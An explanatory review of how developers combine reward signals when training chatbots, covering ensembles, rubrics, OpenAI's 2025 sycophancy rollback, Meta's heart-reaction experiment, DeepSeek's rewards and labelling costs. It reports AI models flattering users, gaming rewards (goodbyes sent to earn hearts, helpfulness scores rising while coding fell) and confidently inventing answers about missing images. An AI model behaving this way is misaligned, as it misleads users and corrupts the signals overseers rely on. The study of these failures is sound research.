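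Those results come from the measures used in training, so improvement was expected. In a partly separate test, GPT-4 judged helpfulness, safety and conciseness together. It picked UPO's answers over the dataset's chosen answers 32.3% of the time, against 20.2% for KTO's. The models had scored 29.4% before any preference training, so much of UPO's lead over KTO came from avoiding the decline that KTO caused. That decline was worst in the small models, which tended to ramble. With the 13-billion-parameter model, UPO's lead was 2.6 points, within the margin of error.

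Imitating the dataset could have stopped the rambling even without a safety or readability reward. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a run with the imitation term but equal weights for all answers, which the main results don't include.

### Rules extracted from preferences, and rubrics

Another approach turns preference labels into explicit rules. In *AutoRule* (2025), Wang and Xiong had a reasoning model explain why the chosen answer in each pair was better, then extracted rules from its explanations and merged them into one list. During training, an AI judge checked each answer against the list, and they added the share of rules the answer met to its score from an ordinary reward model. A Llama 3 8B model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test marked by an AI judge, that was 28.6% higher in relative terms than when trained with the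 reward model alone.

Extracting rules may remove some random rating errors, because a careless click is unlikely to produce an explanation that recurs across hundreds of pairs. But a taste that many raters share would recur, so a general preference for flattery could become a rule about praising the user. The rules come from the same labels as the reward model, so they can't provide independent evidence that the raters were right.

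Rubrics can bring in outside knowledge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a checklist for each question, guided by a reference answer. An AI judge then scored answers against the checklist. Compared with asking a judge for a single overall score, the best rubric version improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

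HealthBench is scored with rubrics, so it favours a model trained on them. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark uses known answers instead of rubrics. But the experiment compares two kinds of AI judging, so it doesn't show whether rubrics make up for unstable human ratings. Rubrics written by a language model can also repeat that model's mistakes, especially if a similar model does the judging.

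### Limiting each component

A developer can also stop rewarding further improvement in a component once it is good enough, as UPO does with readability. If $g$ is the school grade needed to read an answer, the reward is $(9-g)/5$, limited to between 0 and 1. An answer at grade 6.5 earns 0.5 and one at grade 4 earns 1. Simpler answers also earn 1, so the model has no incentive to make its language childish.

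To set fixed limits, a developer has to know where each one should be. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with a combination of reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They found that each component stopped being a useful guide beyond a certain level, which depended on how the components were correlated. A limit set for one component alone may therefore be wrong once another is added.

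The method adjusts the weights during training. Suppose answers get worse once their average politeness score exceeds 6. The method rewards politeness as usual up to that limit, then lowers its weight, which can become negative, to bring the average back down. This improved results on a separate evaluation measure, and developers don't have to choose fixed weights. But they still need to find the limit for each component, which requires a more trustworthy measure of quality than the components themselves. If the limits come from ratings by the same inconsistent people, they will be uncertain too.

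### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models trained on the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared averaging the models' scores with more cautious rules, such as using the lowest score.

Suppose five reward models score an odd answer at 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 2.9 and 3.1. The average of 2.4 may be enough for the answer to win, but the lowest score is 0.2. Using the lowest score protects against answers that exploit a flaw in some of the models. But if all five overrate a flattering answer by two points, the lowest score is also two points too high.

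Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the simulated rater. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped at random. In both cases, the cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N selection and improved quality by up to 70% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and they prevented it when combined with a small drift penalty. This is direct evidence that combining scores can help when labels are unreliable, although the ensemble used no new source of information and the flips were random.

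Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single reward models, especially when their members were trained separately, first on text and then on preference labels. Even those ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member gave high scores to some of the same bad habits, and combining the scores could not reveal them.

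RewardAgent's results fit this pattern. The version that combined ArmoRM with GPT-4o mini's direct judgments, also a small ensemble, barely beat ArmoRM alone. The large gains came when GPT-4o mini gathered evidence that the reward model hadn't used.

### Do the gains only reflect the tests?

Adding a word-count signal to training will probably improve results on a test of word counts. Many of these experiments have a milder form of this circularity. HARMO added a correctness check and measured correct answers, UPO used the same safety classifier for training and testing, and BalancedDPO evaluated its results with the same voters it used in training.

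Despite the overlap, better results on a fair test of correctness are a real improvement, because users want correct answers. But a developer also needs to know whether anything else got worse. RewardAgent provides some evidence, because Peng and colleagues used it to label training data and then tested the trained model on a wide range of tasks. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a pair for DPO.

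| Test | Before DPO | Labels from ArmoRM | Labels from RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.9 | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

With labels from the reward model alone, the model became better at conversation but lost about three points on factual questions. Adding the checks prevented that loss without lowering the conversation score. MT-Bench measures general quality and doesn't specifically favour either check, so this is fairly good evidence that the gains didn't make the model worse elsewhere. The results were less clear with ready-made answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback, where RewardAgent's labels raised the TriviaQA score by 2.6 points compared with ArmoRM's but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.0 to 5.8.

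HERO answers the objection differently. Its training check can't reliably mark answers in the awkward formats used in HardVerify-Math, but training on easy problems still improved the 4-billion-parameter model's answers there. The improvement therefore went beyond learning to satisfy the check, though only within maths and not with every model.

Neither experiment tested whether added signals compensate for unstable ratings. Among the main experiments described here, only the one by Coste and colleagues varied the reliability of the labels, and it added more reward models rather than a new kind of signal. RewardAgent's gains could come from correcting mistakes that even perfectly consistent raters would make, such as failing to check facts in a fluent answer.

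A direct test would vary both the consistency of the ratings and the use of a factuality check. Researchers could ask the same people to rate each pair of responses twice, then train one reward model on the pairs they judged consistently and another on an equal number they judged inconsistently, matched for topic and difficulty. They would then train language models with each reward model, with and without the factuality check, and have people with plenty of time judge the results. If the check compensates for instability, it should help more with the inconsistent labels. If it helps equally with both, it is correcting some other problem.

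## Reports from developers and live products

Companies with live chatbots can test a combination of signals on millions of real conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI added a behavioural signal to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once. When choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The weight on each signal affects the finished model, but OpenAI gives no figures.

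OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Using the votes was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts, and safety evaluations, which mostly concern malicious users. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compares their votes, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users.

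The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release process had no evaluation for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

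The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

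### Misleading votes or a weakened safeguard

OpenAI's explanation changed slightly within a few days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

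Both explanations could be true, as a small example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, the votes score the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one, and the weights on the two signals add up to one.

| Weight on votes | Primary signal's contribution | Votes' contribution | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
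| 20% | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| 40% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

When votes get 40% of the weight, the honest answer loses its entire one-point lead. It loses 0.4 points because the primary signal has less weight and 0.6 points because voters prefer flattery.

If flattery had not affected the votes, the honest answer would still lead by 0.6 points at that weight. Dilution alone therefore can't make the flattering answer score higher, unless some other signal already favoured it. It can still make the finished model more flattering, because a smaller lead does less to correct any tendency to flatter that the model had before reinforcement learning.

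If the votes themselves were the main problem, a developer should drop them or replace them with a better measure of what users want, but if the main problem was that they diluted the primary signal, they could stay as long as that signal kept enough weight. OpenAI could have tested which problem mattered more by training one version of the update without the votes and another with the votes and a stronger primary signal. It reports neither experiment and describes its diagnosis as an early assessment.

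The A/B test was a poor check on the new signal because it used thumbs-up votes to measure whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model to earn them. A model that had learned to win votes by flattery would do well on that measure.

The testers who felt uneasy about the model gave a better warning than any of the metrics, so the episode is also evidence against trusting metrics over human judgment. It is hard to tell from one release how much better their warning was. Expert testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't report how many such warnings came before updates that caused no trouble.

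### Sycophancy as a training signal

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback.

OpenAI then made a sycophancy score part of the training reward. The *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report the company published with the model in August 2025, describes scoring answers to realistic conversations for this purpose. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

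The live result is the more informative of the two because it comes from a random sample of real answers. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the new reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the results. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader recognises as sycophancy rather than sycophancy in general.

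*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that targeting obvious sycophancy is an improvement in the short term but could eventually produce forms of it that users don't notice. This worry is speculative, though it fits the experiments in which training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. A developer could test it with a measure on which subtle flattery would still score badly, such as whether users who start out mistaken about a topic have more accurate beliefs after discussing it.

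Reducing sycophancy did not please everyone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. A commenter on *Adam Newgas's Shortform* says many people asked OpenAI to bring the old model back after GPT-5 came out, but attributes much of the trouble to tighter usage limits at launch and what the commenter considered less intelligent models. The complaints are therefore poor evidence of how much people miss flattery. They are also poor evidence that preferences changed between April and August, because different users may have complained each time.

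Anderson and colleagues think the underlying mistake is rewarding what pleases a user in the moment. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. OpenAI has similarly promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction.

Anderson and colleagues accept that such a signal would be hard to train on. If someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend, the effect on the friendship may not be clear for a month, by which time the person has had dozens of other conversations. Such outcomes are also much rarer than thumbs-up ratings, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Another weakness is that a chatbot might raise long-term satisfaction by changing what a person finds satisfying.

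Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is easier to measure but could reward dependence, because a user who depends on a chatbot will return often. Anderson and colleagues note that the better outcome sometimes involves using the chatbot less.

### Later measurements at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI also compared the model's 15 August and 3 October versions, using evaluations that included a new one for emotional reliance. Language models graded these evaluations, so the results carry the usual uncertainties of AI judges.

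Most of OpenAI's later published safety results come from fixed test sets, not live traffic. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says its results come from such tests except where noted. A fixed test can show that a model handles particular hard cases better, but not how often those cases arise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists emotional reliance among six areas in which Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with users under 18. These tests use deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because it changes its policies, graders and test data over time. People outside the company therefore can't measure improvement by comparing GPT-4o's score of 0.145 with a current model's.

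OpenAI could make such a comparison by rescoring a fixed set of anchor items with each new grader.

### The goblin problem

An error in one reward signal can spread far through a model's behaviour. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

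The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses. But a third of the mentions came from outside that personality, where nobody had meant the signal to apply.

Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a style once a reward has reinforced it, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as examples to imitate or as preference data. A flaw in one signal can then reach other parts of training as ordinary-looking text, and lowering the signal's weight afterwards won't remove it.

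OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that goblins were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had the personality.

Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless and unusually easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured agreement, a habit of agreeing could spread in the same way, but a developer couldn't find it by searching for a word.

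### Meta's test of heart reactions

Meta's live experiment is the most informative because it compared models that differed only in how much weight they gave to user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) used "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

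The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. When the share of a new user's messages that received a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up votes, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down votes they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for first-day activity, but it can't show that hearts cause people to return, since people who already enjoy chatbots may both give hearts and come back.

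Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users would react to an answer with a heart. Meta heavily oversampled answers with hearts, to 10% of the data. It treated all answers without hearts as negative examples, although most users who leave no reaction probably don't mean anything by it.

Each example was a single answer rather than a comparison, which usually makes it harder to learn what a better answer looks like. To measure the effect, the researchers kept only one answer from each pair in a public preference dataset. A reward model trained on the single answers lost only about 3% in accuracy at picking the preferred answer.

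The heart model predicted user behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on a separate safety model to counteract it.

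They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a weighted combination of three reward models, for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety models had learned from trained raters' choices and annotations. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

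| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions (live) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this increase and just under 1% to 19% for the 9.7% increase. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The smaller gain in particular could be due to chance.

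Han and colleagues report a helpfulness loss of 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher. These percentages don't mean much, because only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that raters would prefer the version without hearts about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

Helpfulness fell even though its weight never changed and, according to Han and colleagues, it was generally positively correlated with hearts. Their explanation is that effort spent on improving one score leaves less for the others. This supports the dilution account of the ChatGPT update because it suggests that a new signal can weaken an old one without directly opposing it.

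### Saying goodbye to earn a heart

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to exploit this. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model replied each time with good wishes and a goodbye.

Han and colleagues found this kind of repetition only at the higher weight. Their table therefore lists no visible reward hacking for the model with the lower weight, which they consider a healthy balance. But goodbyes nearly tripled in that model too, and both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Whether this counts as hacking depends on what people wanted from the conversation, which heart counts don't measure.

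The answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People are most likely to rely on a chatbot emotionally in these areas, so this is where a developer would most want a second measure of whether users are better off. The paper reports no such measure from the live test, and the outcome it does report is the one that training rewarded.

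The researchers controlled the problem by trying several weights and choosing one that looked acceptable. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score. Giving correctness priority worked well in maths training, and a similar rule might prevent pointless goodbyes. The rule would not help when the helpfulness model also overrates an answer.

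### Social-media ranking

Han and colleagues borrowed from recommendation systems the idea of learning from reactions. YouTube, Facebook and similar services have long used clicks, views and likes to predict what each person will respond to. Platforms also survey some users about whether a post was worth their time, and estimate the quality of posts in other ways. A simple ranking formula might use a weighted sum of these predictions.

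Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on post A and a 30% chance of calling it worthwhile in a survey. For post B, the chances are 6% and 60%. If a click counts for one point and a good survey answer for $w$ points, A scores $0.10+0.30w$ and B scores $0.06+0.60w$. B ranks first when $w$ exceeds about 0.13. Better predictions would make the percentages more accurate but, as in the kidney example, people would still have to choose the weight.

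Surveys may have an advantage because users answer them after the experience, but the answers can be as unstable as other ratings, and only some users respond.

Showing that adding surveys or quality measures makes a feed better for its users would take a randomised trial with an outcome that the ranking formula doesn't reward, and Han and colleagues don't describe one. The long use of behavioural data shows only that companies can train very large systems on it.

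The comparison with chatbots is also limited because a ranking system chooses among posts that people have written, though those people may learn to write what it promotes. A chatbot writes the answer itself, so it can keep producing new variations on whatever earns a reaction.

GPT-5's router works more like a feed, in that it chooses whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. The router could learn to choose the more flattering model, and the correctness measure would discourage this only on questions where correctness can be measured.

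### DeepSeek's division of labour

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules wherever they can check an answer. For example, the model has to put the answer to a maths problem in a box so that a program can find it, and test cases show whether code works.

A reward model scores the rest. If a question has a known answer that can be phrased in many ways, the model checks whether the response matches it. For requests such as creative writing, it scores the response without a reference answer. DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each verdict, to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

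DeepSeek also used V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, V3 picked the better answer 87.0% of the time when it judged once and 89.6% when it took the majority of six verdicts. DeepSeek says the method significantly improved performance in subjective evaluations but gives no figure.

The report calls rule-based checks resistant to manipulation. That is fair for checks that match a boxed number, but too strong for code, because the audits of SWE-bench found tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

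*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on a demanding maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its performance outside reasoning tasks was limited, problems that the rewards did nothing to discourage.

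For R1, the released model, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the share of words in the right language. When the company trained a smaller model with and without this reward, the mixing grew worse over time without it. The reward kept the language consistent and left maths results about the same, but coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable answers. The signal is objective, since a program can count the words, but DeepSeek included it based on a judgment about what people want.

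### Preference labels without raters

R1's reward for helpfulness came from 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek then averaged the scores, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length across the dataset.

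These steps address the random variation, position bias and length bias of AI judges, but none would remove a bias toward flattery or confident wording. Dropping the close pairs also leaves the reward model without examples of the small differences that people judge least consistently.

The labels still depend on human taste when V3 replaces the raters, because V3 was trained partly on human-written text and on answers that human annotators had checked.

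DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one training run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell.

The remedy resembles stopping early, which works as well as a drift penalty in experiments with simulated raters. The rule-based rewards for maths and code were active throughout the stage, which may also have limited the damage. DeepSeek doesn't report results for R1 with 200 steps of preference rewards or with human labels, so 400 steps may be a good choice but not the best.

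On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on users' votes between answers from two unnamed models. This is reasonable evidence that a company can build a popular chatbot without buying preference labels for helpfulness. It is weaker evidence that the labels used in training were right, since a judge that shared the voters' biases would also produce a popular model.

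### Recipes from OpenAI and DeepSeek since R1

Developers can extend automatic checks by creating situations in which the right behaviour is known in advance. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the reasoning model tasks it couldn't complete, such as browsing with a broken tool or answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. A grader doesn't need to know the correct answer, because any confident answer must be made up.

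In tests with missing images, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%. Both tests closely resemble the training tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, GPT-5's rate was still 17%, down from 47% for o3.

DeepSeek changed how it combines signals for V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company first trains separate specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own field. It used to follow this with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks and rewards, but replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes answers and learns to make its word choices more like those a specialist would have made.

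This avoids some of the scale problem, because the final model learns from the specialists' probabilities and DeepSeek never has to add their rewards together. DeepSeek still has to decide how many prompts to use from each field, which also affects what the final model does best.

Distillation passes on a specialist's faults along with its skills. If the writing specialist had learned to flatter, the final model would learn to flatter on writing prompts, and developers would have no reward score to help them trace the cause. They would have to check each specialist before combining it with the others.

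OpenAI has published less about how it combines signals in its newest models. In the summary of its safety report on Astra, OpenAI credits improved alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain which signals it used or how it weighted them.

### Why company accounts are hard to interpret

All of these accounts come from the companies that built the models. The companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the live tests. OpenAI's account of what happened with the ChatGPT update is fairly credible, because the company had little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing failure. Its explanation of the cause deserves more caution, since only OpenAI has seen the data behind it.

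The accounts differ in how well they isolate the effect of a signal.

| Account | Randomised test with users | Same training without the signal | Main outcome also used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 ChatGPT update | Yes, on a small number of users | Not reported | Partly, A/B results included thumbs votes |
| GPT-5's sycophancy reward | Yes, early results | Not reported | Possibly |
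| Meta's heart reactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R1's preference rewards | Not reported | Not reported | No, DeepSeek used benchmarks and Chatbot Arena |

Meta's study is the only one of the four with a proper control, but its main outcome was the same quantity that training rewarded. None of the companies measured how consistently their raters or users would repeat a judgment, so their results can't show whether an added signal made up for unstable ratings or corrected some other fault.

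Changing several things at once makes a failure harder to trace. The ChatGPT update included at least three changes (votes, memory and fresher data), and OpenAI suspects that they caused trouble only in combination. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models. A smaller design takes four: the full update and three versions that each leave out one change. If sycophancy dropped sharply only in the version without the votes, the votes would be a necessary part of the problem. With ten changes, the smaller design takes 11 models and the complete one takes 1,024, so a company has to choose which suspicions justify another training run.

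## What each signal costs and how to divide a budget

A developer has to pay for the signals as well as the training runs, and prices vary widely with the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people with GPT-5.2 at labelling hate speech in TikTok comments. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) priced pairs of answers for preference training.

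| Task | Price per item, people | Price per item, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in a comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Meaning of "they", crowdworkers | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label | Not reported |
| Meaning of "they", local students | $0.69 | Not reported |
| Pair of chatbot answers | $1.30–1.55 | $0.010 |
| Pair of summaries | $1.30–1.55 | $0.019 |

Each usable label on the pronoun task cost more than twice its nominal price because the researchers paid all the crowdworkers but discarded more than half of the labels. The $1.30–1.55 is a rough estimate. Banerjee and colleagues took a 2022 project in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots and divided its wage bill by the number of conversations.

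The AI price for a pair covers writing both answers and collecting 32 votes from Qwen-3-32B, a mid-sized open model. The votes make up about 99% of that price. On chatbot answers, an average of 92% of the votes matched the majority, so three votes would probably have given the same label for most pairs at a tenth of the price.

People needed one to two hours for 100 pronoun examples. A language model takes seconds to minutes per item, and a developer can run many copies at once.

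A textbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Raters who like flattery are more biased than this rule suggests, but the distinction matters for a budget because buying more labels reduces only the noise.

### Why expert labels get scarcer

Public prices for a single expert label are hard to find. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes a smaller data-vendor contract costing about $500,000 over six weeks. The vendor delivers weekly batches, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early ones. Buyers have to book maths and coding specialists weeks ahead.

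Harder tasks cost more to label because they take longer and fewer people can do them. For example, a one-minute comparison by a rater who earns $12 an hour costs 20 cents, while an hour-long proof check by a mathematician who charges $100 an hour costs 500 times as much. Lambert expects people to remain essential for work at the limits of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. If so, the work left for people as models improve will be the most expensive kind.

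AI tools can help a rater with a task that is slightly too hard. The guidelines for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, covered the use of language models and web search. But a label produced with AI help is partly an AI judgment, so it may share some errors with an AI judge's labels.

### Building a check and running it

Lambert calls the label from a check such as the one for all-lowercase text "free", and the check is almost free to run. It also takes little work to build, because one line of code works for any prompt, whereas unit tests have to fit a particular programming problem.

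Suppose an engineer charges $100 to write the tests for one problem, and reviewing an answer by hand costs $5. The tests then cost as much as reviewing 20 answers. Reinforcement learning may produce hundreds of answers to the same problem, so tests are usually cheaper there. Hand review is cheaper for a problem that a developer will use only once.

### User reactions

A thumbs-up costs nothing in wages, but few people leave one. In Meta's test, users left about one heart reaction per thousand messages. At that rate, a product with 10,000 messages a day would need 50 days to collect 500 reactions.

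The people who react may also differ from those who don't. The blog post *Preference Data on a Budget* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that heavy users supply more of the signal than casual ones, but it gives no data. Suppose 10% of users react ten times as often as the rest, and 70% of these heavy users prefer short answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 56% of reactions would favor short answers, although only 43% of users prefer them. Counting each user once would correct this imbalance but would still leave out people who never react.

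### A $1,000 evaluation

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to estimate how often people would find a chatbot's answers acceptable. A human rating costs $2 and an automatic score costs one cent. If the developer spent the whole budget on human ratings, it would buy 500.

Prediction-powered inference can combine the two, and its variance formula gives the best split. If $n$ is the number of human labels, $N$ the number of automatic scores, $r$ their correlation, and $c_h$ and $c_g$ the two prices, the best ratio is

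$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{1-r^2}{r^2}}$$

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule in terms of the score's average squared error. With a correlation of 0.7, the ratio is 0.072, or about one human label for every 14 scores.

| Plan | Human labels | Automatic scores | Equivalent human labels | Standard error near 50% |
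|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 500 | 0 | 500 | 2.24 points |
| Correlation 0.7 | 468 | 6,480 | 857 | 1.71 points |
| Correlation 0.3 | 489 | 2,175 | 526 | 2.18 points |

At a correlation of 0.7, a developer who buys judge scores with the money for 32 human labels gets the precision of 857 labels, 357 more than the whole budget would buy. At 0.3, the gain is only 26 labels, for a total of 526. Unlimited free scores would raise these totals only to 980 and 549. Better agreement with people is worth more than a lower price, up to a point. A judge that cost ten cents a score would need a correlation above about 0.81 to beat the one-cent judge at 0.7.

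A developer doesn't need to find the exact split. In the first case, spending anything from $20 to $200 on scores gives at least the precision of about 770 human labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests checking whether the share of the variance due to the expensive labels equals their share of the budget. In the example, both are 94%. The paper's own experiment used expensive labels for 5% of the prompts, when the best share was about 17%. That design still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using expensive labels alone.

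Unstable ratings also make the automatic scores less useful. If 15% of the human labels are reversed at random, the scores' correlation with those labels can fall from 0.7 to 0.49, as in the earlier calculation. The same $1,000 then buys the precision of about 609 human labels instead of 857, and those labels also contain the errors.

The developer needs to know the correlation before choosing the split. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest taking it from a similar evaluation or having the expensive rater label the first 200 items. In this example those labels would cost $400, but they still count towards the final estimate. Only the 0.7 judge would meet Arawjo's thresholds. Because the 0.3 judge offers only a small gain, the developer may reasonably decide not to set it up.

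### Choosing which items people label

The calculation assumes that people label a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule for sending people the items whose automatic scores are likely to differ most from the human labels. Items with a low chance of selection get more weight when selected to keep the estimate unbiased, as in Chew and Williams's method.

On comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five percentage points, but the expensive rater in that test was Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person. On question answering with human labels, the method's choice of items did little better than random selection, partly because the automatic scorer's uncertainty barely varied between items.

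When people change their minds about an item, the judge will often appear to be wrong about it, so the rule will send many of these items to human raters. That is right for estimating an average, but in training it would spend much of the budget on pairs with no settled answer to learn.
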